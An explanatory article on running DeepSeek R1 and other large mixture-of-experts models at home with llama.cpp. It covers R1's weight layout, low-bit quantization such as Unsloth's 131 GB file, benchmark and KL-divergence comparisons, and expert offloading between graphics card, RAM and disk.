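# Running frontier-scale open models at home with llama.cpp: DeepSeek R1, expert offloading and multi-machine inference

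## What is llama.cpp, and why is a 671-billion-parameter model hard to run at home?

llama.cpp is a free, open-source program that runs large language models on ordinary computers. A trained language model is a very large file of learned numbers, called weights or parameters, and llama.cpp does the arithmetic that turns a prompt and those numbers into text. Georgi Gerganov released it in March 2023, shortly after Meta published its LLaMA models. Meta's own code required an NVIDIA graphics card. Gerganov rewrote it in plain C and C++ so that a laptop's main processor could do the work. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), who credits the program with starting the movement to run models locally, quotes its original notes: the goal was to run LLaMA on a MacBook with 4-bit quantization, and Gerganov had "hacked" the thing together "in an evening". Quantization means storing each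 weight in fewer bits than the 16 or so that training usually leaves it with. It saves space and costs some accuracy.

Models for llama.cpp come as GGUF files, a format the project introduced in August 2023. A GGUF file holds the weights and everything else a program needs to use them, such as the model's vocabulary. It records a number format for each block of weights separately, so one file can mix coarse and fine quantization. Gerganov's team joined Hugging Face, the company behind the widely used Transformers library, in February 2026. Bevenius (2026) announced the first release with a formal version number in *llama.cpp v1.0.0* on 13 November 2026. Daws (2026) explains in *Llama.cpp promises stable API with major version rules* that any change that breaks other software now requires a new major version number. This matters mostly to people who build on the program, such as the makers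 of the desktop tools Ollama and LM Studio. The official llama.cpp site lists hardware ranging from laptops and gaming cards to data-center processors.

### DeepSeek R1 and its smaller namesakes

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 as an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, puts R1's reasoning on par with that of OpenAI's o1, which was available only through OpenAI's service. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the model scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, and 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs.

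R1 reaches such scores by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek started from an existing model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers to problems that a program could check. During this training, an early version, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME, and its answers grew steadily longer, to hundreds or thousands of tokens. (A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, about a short word.) One stage of R1's training capped each answer at 32,768 tokens. DeepSeek also admits that R1 sometimes overthinks easy questions, which makes the user wait longer for an answer.

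Many people who said in early 2025 that they were running R1 on a laptop were running one of the "distilled" models that DeepSeek published along with it. These were existing small models from other companies, given further training on R1's outputs. *AraReasoner* (2025), an evaluation of reasoning models on Arabic, lists the ones built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Others used Meta's Llama. The 32-billion model reportedly beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks. But the distilled models have a different design from R1 and at most about a tenth of its 671 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the 7-billion model takes up about 3.5 gigabytes (GB), which nearly any recent laptop can hold.

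### Reading, writing and experts

A model handles a request in two stages. During prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, with another pass through the model for each new token. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) explains why the stages strain different parts of a computer. During prefill, the processor fetches a weight from memory and applies it to every token in the prompt, so it does a lot of arithmetic per fetch. During decode for a single user, it does only one multiplication and one addition for each weight it fetches.

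NVIDIA's H200, a data-center processor, can do about 206 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory. Decoding with 16-bit weights needs only one operation per byte, so more than 99% of the processor's arithmetic capacity goes unused. A company that serves many users gets around this by processing their requests together, so that they share each memory read. Someone running a single conversation at home has no other requests to combine it with.

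R1 is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, so each token uses only some of its weights. The model has 61 layers, and a token's representation, a list of 7,168 numbers, passes through them in order. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes the token by itself. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token uses all the weights in both blocks. R1 works this way only in its first three layers. In the other 58, DeepSeek replaced the feed-forward block with 257 smaller ones, called experts. Every token uses one shared expert, and the other 256 are routed experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores all 256 and selects the eight with the highest scores, leaving the other 248 unused in that layer. It then adds up the eight experts' outputs in proportion to their scores.

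### Where the 671 billion weights are

DeepSeek-AI (2024), in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published the dimensions of the base model, and R1 shares them, so the split between routed experts and everything else is a matter of multiplication. An expert consists of three matrices, each linking the 7,168 numbers of the token to an inner layer of 2,048. This gives 3 × 7,168 × 2,048, or about 44 million weights. The rest follows the same way:

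| Part of the model | Calculation | Billions of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 58 layers × 256 × 44 million | 653.9 |
| Attention | 61 layers × 187 million | 11.4 |
| Shared experts | 58 layers × 44 million | 2.6 |
| Tables turning tokens into numbers and back | 2 × 128,000 × 7,168 | 1.8 |
| Feed-forward blocks of the first three layers | 3 × 3 × 7,168 × 18,432 | 1.2 |
| Routers | 58 layers × 256 × 7,168 | 0.1 |

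The total is 671.0 billion, as it should be. Routed experts make up 97.5% of it, and everything else comes to about 17 billion weights, which the model uses for every token. Eight routed experts in each of 58 layers add another 20 billion. Together these are the 37 billion "active parameters" that DeepSeek advertises, roughly one eighteenth of the model, as *Assembly of Experts* (2025) also notes. (The sum is a little over 37 because a token looks up only one row of the input table. Leaving that table out gives 36.6.)

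*Run DeepSeek R1 Dynamic 1.58-bit* (Daniel and Michael, 2025), a post for the company Unsloth, gives a lower figure for the experts' share, about 88%. The model's published dimensions imply a higher share, and they seem more reliable because they reproduce the model's total size almost exactly.

### Capacity and bandwidth

Two separate limits stand between this model and a home computer, and it is easy to run them together.

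R1 is too large for the memory of most home computers. As released, it takes up about 720 GB, according to Daniel and Michael. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card of the time, has 24 GB of VRAM (fast memory on the card), so the weights alone would fill thirty cards. Ordinary memory (RAM) is cheaper, but desktops rarely support more than a couple of hundred gigabytes.

The MoE design doesn't help here, because the router may choose any expert for the next token. If it chose evenly and independently, a text of 22 tokens would use half of the experts in each layer, and one of 100 tokens about 96%. Real choices are less even. DeepSeek balanced the load across experts during training, but in tests on smaller models it found that experts specialize somewhat by type of text. A long conversation about one subject may therefore use some experts more than others, but no one can predict which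 experts it will never use.

Conversations also take up memory, because the model keeps a record of earlier tokens for its attention blocks. R1 can compress this record to 576 numbers per token in each layer. At 16 bits per number, a program that stores only the compressed form needs about 70 kilobytes per token, or 0.6 GB for 8,192 tokens, which is small compared with the 720 GB of weights. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* reports that the record for GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, is 67 times as large per token.

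Bandwidth decides how fast a model that fits can write. Memory bandwidth is the number of gigabytes that a processor can read from its memory in a second. Decoding a token means reading every active weight once, and this sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A desktop with two channels of DDR5 memory, each moving 8 bytes 5.6 billion times a second, can read about 90 GB/s. If it also had room for the whole model at 8 bits (one byte) per weight, which it doesn't, R1 would require reading 37 GB per token, so the desktop could generate at most 90 ÷ 37, or 2.4, tokens a second. A dense model of the same size would require reading all 671 GB for each token, which would take more than seven seconds. The table adds two real dense models for comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters and the largest of the Qwen-based distilled models.

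| Model at 8 bits per weight | Space needed | Read per token | Ceiling at 90 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 GB | 37 GB | 2.4 tokens/s |
| Dense model of R1's size (hypothetical) | 671 GB | 671 GB | 0.13 tokens/s |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 GB | 405 GB | 0.22 tokens/s |
| R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 32 GB | 32 GB | 2.8 tokens/s |

The full R1 model needs 21 times as much memory as the 32-billion-parameter distilled model, but if it fits, its maximum speed is only slightly lower. This attracted hobbyists in a way that a dense model of R1's size would not have, because they can buy more RAM, while a given machine's memory bandwidth is more or less fixed.

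Even so, 2.4 tokens a second is slow for a model that generates long reasoning. An answer of 5,000 tokens, reasoning included, would take 34 minutes, and one of 32,768 tokens would take almost four hours. Real speeds are lower still, because the formula counts only the time spent reading weights and assumes that memory runs at its full rated speed.

Quantization eases both limits because smaller weights take up less memory and less time to read. At 4 bits, R1 would need about 336 GB, and the speed ceiling would double to 4.9 tokens a second. Unsloth shrank the model much further, to a 131 GB file. The other approach is to split the weights across more than one pool of memory. Expert offloading keeps the weights used for every token in VRAM and the routed experts elsewhere, while llama.cpp's RPC backend uses other machines over a network.

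### When the model is larger than RAM

llama.cpp will start a model that does not fit in RAM, because it uses a facility of the operating system called memory mapping. Normally a program copies a file into RAM before working on it. With memory mapping, it asks the operating system to treat the file on disk as though it were already in memory. Nothing loads at first. When the arithmetic reaches a weight that is not in RAM, the operating system pauses the program, fetches the small stretch of the file that contains it (a "page", typically 4 kilobytes, often with some of its neighbors) and lets the program continue. The page then stays in RAM until something else needs the room. Discarding it costs nothing, since the weights never change and the disk still has them.

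RAM then acts as a cache for the disk, so the amount of RAM affects the model's speed more than whether it runs at all. Daniel and Michael told readers that their compressed R1 would run with 20 GB of RAM and no graphics card, but that it would be "very slow".

A fast solid-state drive reads perhaps 7 GB/s, less than a tenth of the speed of the desktop's RAM. If R1 is stored at 8 bits, with the 17 GB of always-used weights in RAM and every routed expert read from the drive, each token requires 20 GB from disk and takes about three seconds. The 5,000-token answer therefore takes about four hours. With 128 GB of RAM, the remaining space could hold about a sixth of the routed experts, which would save about a sixth of the reading if the router chose evenly. A dense model of the same size would have to read the whole file for each token, which would take more than a minute and a half.

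In practice, the drive is unlikely to reach even 7 GB/s. Manufacturers quote that speed for long, continuous reads, but a program that stops at each missing page reads many small pieces. Also, llama.cpp cannot simply fetch the right experts ahead of time, because the router in each layer selects them using the previous layer's output.

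## How was DeepSeek R1 shrunk to 131 GB, and how much of its ability survived?

When a model doesn't fit in RAM, each gigabyte cut from the file is one less to read from the drive. On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Unsloth published versions of 131 to 212 GB. The smallest stores most of the weights in about 1.56 bits each, which allows just under three possible values per weight. It is not obvious that a model would still work at that precision.

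### Storing a weight in less than two bits

Ordinary quantization works on small blocks of weights that share a scale. In llama.cpp's Q4_0 format, a block has 32 weights. The file stores one scale for the block and a whole number between −8 and 7 for each weight, and Unsloth gives the formula for reading a weight back:

weight ≈ whole number × scale

Suppose the weight with the largest magnitude in a block of 32 is −0.08. The quantizer sets the scale to 0.01, so a weight of 0.034 is stored as 3 and reads back as 0.03. With 4 bits for each weight and 16 for the scale, the block takes 32 × 4 + 16 = 144 bits, or 4.5 per weight. This works well as long as the weights in a block are of similar size. A single weight of −0.8 would raise the scale to 0.1, and 0.034 would round to zero.

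Compressing models much further in the same way fails. One llama.cpp format stores only the sign of each weight and one scale per 128 weights, for a total of 1.125 bits per weight. According to qtum's *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, a page of compressed files on Hugging Face, this format made the 2026 model Kimi K3 unusable.

IQ1_S, the format behind the 131 GB file, gets more out of its bits by storing weights in groups of eight. Before scaling, each weight can only be −1, 0 or 1. Eight such weights can form 3⁸, or 6,561, patterns, and llama.cpp has a fixed list of 2,048 of them, called a codebook. The quantizer picks the listed pattern closest to the real weights and writes down its position in the list, which takes 11 bits. A block of 256 weights has 32 such positions, or 352 bits. Every 32 weights get another 4 bits, three to adjust the scale and one to nudge all the values slightly up or down, and the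 whole block has a 16-bit scale. That makes 352 + 32 + 16 = 400 bits, or 1.5625 per weight. (Unsloth's label for the file, "1.58-bit", is presumably log₂ 3, the information in a choice among three values.)

What counts as the closest pattern depends on how the model uses the weights. A weight affects the output only when the model multiplies it by an input number, so an error in a weight whose input is usually near zero does little harm. Before quantizing, the maker of a file can therefore run the original model on sample text and record the average square of each input. This record is the importance matrix. The quantizer then looks for the pattern that minimizes

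sum of (average squared input) × (original weight − stored weight)²

In a mixture-of-experts model, the sample text also has to reach all the experts, but it reaches them very unevenly. qtum ran about 122,000 tokens of code, English and Chinese through Kimi K3, which took 11 hours. In one layer, the busiest of the 896 routed experts handled 57,948 tokens and the least busy handled 52. About one expert in 896 received no tokens. The model can therefore get worse at a language that is rare in the sample text without anyone noticing, so qtum made a quarter of the text Chinese.

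### Unsloth's recipe

Applying IQ1_S to all of R1 wrecks it. Daniel and Michael avoided this by treating the routed experts differently from everything else, which they call dynamic quantization. The number of bits varies between parts of the model but doesn't change while it runs. They kept the attention blocks and the first three layers at 4 or 6 bits, the shared experts at 6, the table that turns tokens into numbers at 4, and the table that turns numbers back into tokens at 6. The routers stayed at 32 bits.

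These parts have only about 17 billion weights in total, so storing them at 5 bits each instead of 1.56 adds roughly 7 GB to the file. R1 uses them for every token, so they are probably the best place to use that extra space.

Most of the routed experts went down to 1.56 bits, but the down-projection matrix, one of the three in each expert, got 2.06 bits in the first three to six expert layers. An expert multiplies the outputs of its other two matrices number by number, and the down-projection turns the products into the expert's output. Multiplying two large numbers gives a much larger one, so a few of the inputs to this matrix can be huge, and they magnify any error in the weights they multiply. Daniel and Michael also point to earlier research on "super weights", single weights that a model can't do without, nearly all of which were in down-projections.

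*When Reasoning Meets Compression* (Zhang, Kwek and colleagues, 2025) found a different weak point in the smaller models distilled from R1. The up-projection of the final layer was one of the most important matrices, and reducing it alone to 3 bits cut average accuracy by 16.3%. Those models are dense, unlike R1, so the result may not carry over, but it doesn't seem settled which weights need protecting.

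The 131 GB file seems to average 1.68 bits per weight. Taking a GB as a billion bytes gives 131 × 8 ÷ 671 = 1.56 bits, which is too low because 1.56 is the smallest number of bits used in the file and other parts use more. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists Unsloth's 212 GB file at 2.70 bits per weight, which works only if a "GB" here is 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more than a billion. If so, the 131 GB file has 141 billion bytes, which gives the 1.68 average.

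The file size is more consistent with routed experts holding 97.5% of the weights than with Daniel and Michael's figure of about 88%. If 97.5% of the weights are stored at 1.56 bits and the rest at about 5, the file comes to roughly 140 billion bytes, almost exactly its real size. With 88%, it would be about 166 billion. The post's figures for attention, shared experts and the first three layers also add up to 7% at most, not the 12% that would remain if routed experts held 88%.

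### The Flappy Bird test

Daniel and Michael tested each file by having it write Flappy Bird in Python. They used one prompt and three random seeds, and scored each program on ten criteria, such as whether the game ran and whether it used random colors. For comparison, they also tested files of similar size that used roughly the same number of bits throughout the model.

| Dynamic file | Score out of 10 | Uniform file | Score out of 10 |
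|---|---|---|---|
| 131 GB | 6.92 | 133 GB | 0 |
| 158 GB | 9.08 | 149 GB | 1.67 |
| 183 GB | 9.17 | 175 GB | 6.17 |

The 133 GB uniform file produced no program and endlessly repeated phrases such as "Colours with dark". According to Unsloth's *DeepSeek-R1 Dynamic 1.58-bit*, which gives the score for each criterion, the uniform files also had importance matrices, so the comparison mainly tests how the bits were distributed across the model. A gap of 6.92 to 0 between files of nearly the same size is too large to be luck, even with only three attempts each.

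The same page shows that none of the three programs from the 131 GB file ran as written. Each contained a stray token that the testers had to remove, such as "score =B4" where the code should have set the score to a number. All three programs from the 158 GB file ran. Daniel and Michael estimate that the 131 GB file produces about one wrong token in 8,000, so an answer of 32,768 tokens would contain about four. To avoid these, they suggest a sampling setting that excludes very unlikely tokens.

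The test is much weaker evidence of how close these files are to R1 itself. Neither the original nor the 212 GB file was scored. With only three programs per file, the difference between 9.08 and 9.17 is meaningless. Flappy Bird is also a popular programming exercise, so R1's training data probably included many versions of it. The people who awarded the points had also made the files.

### Tests by other people

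Zhang and colleagues ran Unsloth's files on four sets of problems: competition mathematics (AIME 2024), logic (FOLIO), the order of events (Temporal Sequences) and questions that require recalling several facts (MuSiQue). The last row of the table is for a much smaller model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen distilled from R1, at 4 bits per weight.

| Model | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences | MuSiQue |
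|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, original | 73.3 | 76.4 | 99.6 | 17.0 |
| R1, 212 GB | 76.7 | 77.8 | 100.0 | 17.0 |
| R1, 158 GB | 66.7 | 78.3 | 99.6 | 15.0 |
| R1, 131 GB | 66.7 | 75.4 | 94.0 | 14.0 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B, 4-bit | 67.8 | 82.3 | 99.1 | 3.3 |

The two smallest files show modest losses. The AIME has 30 questions and each version of R1 was tested on it once, so the drop from 73.3 to 66.7 is two questions. The distilled model in the last row takes up less than 20 GB, yet it did at least as well as the 131 GB file on all three reasoning tests. It did far worse on MuSiQue, so the larger file's advantage may be mostly knowledge.

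Zhao and colleagues at the telecom company China Unicom ran nine benchmarks and repeated the smaller ones several times. They didn't test the 131 GB file. The 212 GB file averaged 85.0, compared with 85.8 for the original R1 through DeepSeek's own service and 84.3 for a standard 3-bit file of 298 GB. The team's own dynamic 3-bit version, at 281 GB, averaged 85.5.

A standard 2-bit file of DeepSeek-V3-0324, an update of the model R1 was built on, did much worse. Its average fell from 80.7 to 71.5, and its AIME score from 57.9 to 31.3. These averages give more weight to the largest tests; the unweighted average fell by about 14%. The standard recipe gives the experts' down-projections more bits than Unsloth's does, but stores most of attention and the shared experts at 2 or 3 bits. The result suggests that those are the wrong places to save space, although the two recipes were tested on different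 models.

Unsloth reports in *DeepSeek-V3.1-GGUF* that its 3-bit version of DeepSeek V3.1, which has the same architecture as R1, scored 75.6% on Aider Polyglot, a benchmark of 225 coding exercises that Unsloth did not write. DeepSeek reports 76.3% for the full model, a difference of one or two exercises. Unsloth also says that a 192 GB "1-bit" version beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but that file averages well over 2 bits. Fernanda24 (2025), a Hugging Face user, found a similarly small gap between compressed and full versions of Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters. The 4-bit file scored 60.9% and the uncompressed model 61.8%.

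### Measuring the distance from the original

Benchmarks can miss damage from quantization. If a quantized model gets ten questions wrong that the original got right, and ten others right that the original got wrong, its score does not change. People who quantize models therefore also compare the two versions token by token. Unsloth's files for Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, are an example. Moonshot released most of K3's parameters at about 4 bits, which left less room to shrink the model than there was with R1. The figures are from Unsloth's *Kimi K3*, except the bits per weight, which are calculated from the sizes.

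| File | Bits per weight | Perplexity | Mean KL divergence | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 594 GB | 1.70 | 2.58 | 0.56 | 78.9% |
| 649 GB | 1.85 | 2.36 | 0.48 | 81.2% |
| 711 GB | 2.03 | 2.13 | 0.38 | 84.1% |
| 861 GB | 2.46 | 1.74 | 0.18 | 90.4% |
| 1,560 GB (original precision) | 4.46 | 1.46 | 0 | 100% |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a real text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and perplexity is one divided by the geometric average of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. The original's 1.46 corresponds to an average probability of 69%, and the smallest file's 2.58 to 39%. Perplexity doesn't compare the two models directly, because a quantized model may predict some tokens better than the original and others worse, and these differences partly cancel.

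KL divergence avoids this by comparing the whole list of probabilities at each position. If the original gives a token probability p and the quantized model gives it q, the divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens. It is zero only when the lists are identical. Top-1 agreement is a simpler measure, the share of positions where both models have the same most likely token. The most likely token differs from the original's about one time in five for the 594 GB file, which has about as many bits per weight as the 131 GB version of R1, and one time in ten for the 861 GB file.

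Perplexities from different tests aren't comparable. qtum measured the same 594 GB file on Wikipedia text and got 1.88, against 1.35 for the original. For R1, a user's post called *Perplexity comparsion results (Updated)* ranks all four dynamic files. The two largest matched a standard 2-bit file, and a standard 3-bit file did clearly better. This seems to conflict with the benchmark results of Zhao and colleagues, but the user tested on only a short text of their own, and the program often failed partway through.

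A larger file isn't always better. Unsloth found that another maker's 725 GB file of K3 had a perplexity of 96, and credits its own file's better result to its recipe and calibration. That may be only part of the explanation. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 GGUF* describes a 431 GB file with a perplexity of 21.7, while a 337 GB file of the same model had 4.1. Its maker suspects that the 2-bit format breaks down on models of this kind. Unsloth's 711 GB file uses that format without trouble, so the format doesn't always fail.

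### Long answers and agents

A different token is often harmless, since there are many ways to phrase a sentence. But each token depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake affects everything after it. Unsloth tested this on Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model than R1, by having the original and quantized versions each write 32 tokens in response to each of 300 prompts. A quantized version with 77% top-1 agreement scored only 8%, apparently the share of prompts for which all 32 tokens matched. If disagreements occurred at random, the figure would be about 0.02%, so they must cluster.

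In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) found that quantized models diverged most from the originals where the original's next word was uncertain, at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and least on mathematical symbols. So a quantized model can still mostly do the steps of a calculation, but it is more likely to abandon one line of reasoning and start another.

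In the most extreme case, a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, 3-bit quantization cut the score on a mathematics benchmark from 85.6% to 47.0% and lengthened the average answer from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. In 139 of its 265 failures, the model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Making 50 hesitation words less likely shortened answers by 12 to 23% on average across the models tested, usually with no loss of accuracy.

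At 2.4 tokens a second, the extra 18,200 tokens from such hesitation would take someone running R1 at home about two hours. Larger models seem to avoid the worst effects, since a 14-billion-parameter model lost only 4 points on average at 3 bits, but Lotfi and colleagues tested nothing above 32 billion. Another study, *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), found larger losses on harder tasks and in models trained by reinforcement learning, as R1 was.

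Stray tokens do even more harm in agent work, where a model calls tools and acts on the results over many steps, because a malformed command fails. Unsloth advises against using 1-bit files for it, warning that they loop, return empty answers or call tools endlessly, and that only general knowledge survives such heavy compression. Yet on the same page, Unsloth reports that a 1-bit version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from November 2026, scored 65.8% on the software-engineering benchmark DeepSWE and 69.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a command line. Unsloth based its warning on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and larger models may be less affected. It gives no scores for the uncompressed DeepSeek model alongside these, so they can't be used to measure how much ability the model lost to compression.

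## How can a model be split across processors and machines?

Even the 131 GB file is more than five times the size of an RTX 4090's memory, so a home computer has to divide the model between the card and ordinary RAM. Where each part goes greatly affects speed, because the card reads its memory at about 1,000 GB/s, eleven times as fast as the desktop in the earlier examples reads its RAM.

### Moving whole layers

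When R1 came out, llama.cpp users divided a model by layers. They told the program how many complete layers to put on the card, and the main processor (CPU) handled the rest from RAM. Daniel and Michael gave a formula for how many would fit:

layers on the card = VRAM ÷ file size × 61 − 4

For a 24 GB card and the 131 GB file, this gives 24 ÷ 131 × 61 − 4 = 7.2, so seven layers. Subtracting four presumably leaves room for the record of the conversation and intermediate results. The formula can underestimate how many layers fit. *a note on deepseek r1* describes a machine with four RTX 4090s that each held seven layers of the 158 GB file, where the formula allows five. Even so, the four expensive cards held only 28 layers, less than half the model, and they could hold only eight layers of a standard 4-bit file.

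Storing whole layers of a mixture-of-experts model in VRAM is a poor use of it. In the 131 GB file, a layer with experts takes up about 2.35 GB. Routed experts make up 2.2 GB of that, and each token uses only eight of the layer's 256. A gigabyte of routed experts in VRAM therefore saves the CPU from reading about 31 MB of RAM per token, while a gigabyte of attention weights saves it from reading the whole gigabyte.

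### Keeping the experts in RAM

Expert offloading therefore splits each layer between the card and the CPU. The card holds the 17 billion weights that every token uses, and the routed experts stay in RAM. In each of the 58 expert layers, the card computes attention and runs the router and the shared expert. The CPU then receives the token's 7,168 numbers and the list of eight experts the router selected, reads those experts from RAM, and sends their combined output back to the card.

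The user sets this up with the `--override-tensor` option, or `-ot`. A GGUF file stores weights in named blocks called tensors, and all those that hold routed experts have "exps" in their names. The user first assigns every layer to the card, then adds an exception such as `-ot ".ffn_.*_exps.=CPU"`, which keeps all tensors with matching names in RAM.

This comparison of the two methods again assumes that the always-used weights in the 131 GB file average 5 bits and the routed experts average 1.56 bits. Each token needs 16.2 billion always-used weights (10.1 GB), not counting the input table, and 20.4 billion routed expert weights (4.0 GB). The CPU reads RAM at 90 GB/s and the card reads VRAM at 1,000 GB/s. They run one after the other, so their times add up.

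| Where the weights are | Read from VRAM per token | Read from RAM per token | Speed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in RAM | 0 | 14.1 GB | 6.4 tokens/s |
| Seven whole layers on the card | 1.5 GB | 12.6 GB | 7.1 tokens/s |
| Everything except routed experts on the card | 10.1 GB | 4.0 GB | 18 tokens/s |

Putting seven whole layers on the GPU raises the maximum speed by about a tenth, while expert offloading nearly triples it. The second gain is large partly because Unsloth compressed the experts much more than the rest of the model. With 4 bits for every weight, the same calculation gives 8.2 tokens a second for expert offloading and 4.9 for RAM alone.

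The always-used weights fill only about 11 GB of the card. The remaining space can hold a long conversation or the experts of a few layers. The experts still need about 130 GB of RAM. If the computer has less, it has to read some of them from disk.

### KTransformers and ik_llama.cpp

llama.cpp was not the first program to run R1 this way. KTransformers, a separate program from researchers at Tsinghua University, already kept the experts on the CPU when Iwan Kawrakow added the override option to ik_llama.cpp in February 2025. Kawrakow had designed IQ1_S and other low-bit formats for llama.cpp before starting this fork, a separately developed copy of the program. Kawrakow (2025) wrote that the option seemed to amount to most of KTransformers' "secret sauce", and credited the idea for it to a proposal already under discussion at llama.cpp.

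Kawrakow's own computer was too small for R1, so he tested the option on DeepSeek-Lite, a 16-billion-parameter model with a similar design. Decoding rose from 28.7 tokens a second on the CPU alone to 45.3 with the card's help. In another run, the CPU's work on the experts took 73% of the time, the card's work on everything else took 11%, and coordination took the remaining 16%. Copying data between the two was only a small part of that coordination. While working on the experts, the CPU read memory at 55.5 GB/s, close to the highest speed Kawrakow had seen on that machine, about 60 GB/s. The bandwidth rule therefore describes the CPU's part well, but the total speed falls short of the ceiling because each processor also waits for the other.

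A user called ubergarm tested the fork on DeepSeek V3-0324, which is the same size as R1, in a format of a little over 2 bits per weight on a computer with a 24 GB RTX 3090 Ti. The results appear in the discussion of a later change by Kawrakow (2025). The first measurement was 4.2 tokens a second, and the next four, with up to 2,048 tokens already in the conversation, were between 9.3 and 9.5. The model didn't fit in RAM and VRAM together, so the program also read from a fast solid-state drive. The first run was probably slow because few of the experts had been loaded into RAM yet.

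At 9.4 tokens a second, a drive that supplies almost 6 GB/s can deliver at most 0.64 GB per token. The experts for one token took up at least 3.8 GB, so most of them must already have been in RAM. For this test, ubergarm had also set the program to use six experts per layer instead of eight. That cuts the reading by a quarter but changes the model's output, and nobody in the discussion measured by how much.

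Reading the prompt was slow, at 17 to 20 tokens a second, so a 4,000-token document takes between three and four minutes to process before the answer begins. A prompt of that length needs most of the experts in every layer, and the CPU is slow at the heavy arithmetic involved.

llama.cpp can reduce this cost by copying the selected experts to the card, which is much faster at arithmetic. In Aman, in *Prefetching Weights in llama.cpp*, the programmer describes going further and loading the next layer's weights while the card is still working on the current one. This works well for dense models. In an MoE model it means loading all of the next layer's experts before the router has chosen any, and Aman expects this to make many large MoE models slower.

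The fork's main advantage with long conversations came from the change ubergarm was testing, a faster way for NVIDIA cards to do attention on DeepSeek's compressed record. With about 61,000 tokens in the conversation, it sped up DeepSeek-Lite from 30 to 94 tokens a second. But on the large model, the new setting produced nonsense when ubergarm asked it to count to ten in French. The older setting produced the reliable 9.3 to 9.5 tokens a second. Kawrakow suspected that the problem was related to the number of attention heads, 16 in the small model and 128 in the large one, but he had no computer on which to check.

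By May 2025, expert offloading had become standard practice in llama.cpp too. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-R1-0528*, a guide to that month's update of R1, recommends it for a 185 GB file and gives an expected speed of around 5 tokens a second with a 24 GB card. *Run DeepSeek-R1-0528 Dynamic 1-bit GGUFs* (Daniel and Michael, 2025) gives about 4 in one place and 3 in another, and 1 without a card. These figures look more like rough estimates than measurements. They are also far below the ceiling in the table, probably because the guides assume as little as 64 GB of RAM, which would leave more than half of the file on disk.

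### Letting the program choose

Writing the patterns by hand was awkward. One user in the ik_llama.cpp discussion had four graphics cards and needed five patterns to assign each layer's experts to a card or to RAM. llama.cpp later added two simpler options. `--cpu-moe` keeps all the routed experts in RAM, while `--n-cpu-moe N` keeps only the routed experts of N layers there, so the user can lower N until the card is full. In September 2025, jacekpoplawski (2025) added the second option to *llama-bench*, the project's benchmark program, which made it easier to time different settings.

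Newer versions of llama.cpp choose a split by default, based on how much memory is free, but the choice can be poor. In *Nineteen gigabytes of my 3090 sat empty. The 3060 kept up* (2026), Bartlett, who tests models on cheap hardware, ran a 177-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB RTX 3090. At default settings, llama.cpp put only 5.4 GB on the card. Keeping the experts of only 29 layers in RAM made the model 34 to 40% faster.

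All of these methods fix each expert's location when the program starts. Zhong, Wang and Chen (2026), in *APTO*, measured the effect on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model running in KTransformers, which they class among the systems with a fixed split. The card sat idle for 93.7% of the time spent on experts, waiting for the CPU. When another program was using the CPU heavily, each token took 3.6 times as long. This is realistic, because a coding agent often compiles or tests software on the same computer. Their own system, built on llama.cpp, puts the selected experts in a queue, and the card and the CPU take them from opposite ends as each becomes free. On average, it decoded about 1.5 times as fast as the systems they compared it with, or 3.5 times as fast with other programs running.

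llama.cpp itself moved in this direction in late 2026. In October, it gained a cache that keeps recently used experts in spare VRAM. If the router selects an expert in the cache, the card can use it immediately. Otherwise, the program has to upload it from RAM. In November, a second option, the CPU share, let the CPU compute some of these missing experts while the card worked on others.

*llama.cpp's MoE Cache on a 3060* (Bartlett, 2026) tested both on an old desktop with a 12 GB graphics card, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active.

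| Setup | Layers with experts in RAM | Decoding speed |
|---|---|---|
| Best split without a cache | 24 of 40 | 37.5 tokens/s |
| Three more layers moved to RAM | 27 | 34.5 tokens/s |
| The same, with a 1.8 GB cache | 27 | 39.4 tokens/s |
| 2.4 GB cache, CPU takes 80% of missing experts | 27 | 55.7 tokens/s |

The cache alone made the model only about 5% faster, because moving layers out of VRAM to make room for it, as Bartlett did, offset some of the gain. Every expert missing from the cache also had to be uploaded to the GPU at 8 GiB/s, while the CPU could read the same experts from RAM at 25 GiB/s. Splitting the missing experts in proportion to those speeds would give the CPU 76% of them, close to the 80% that llama.cpp's tuning script chose. With the 80% setting, the model ran 1.48 times as fast as the best setup without a cache.

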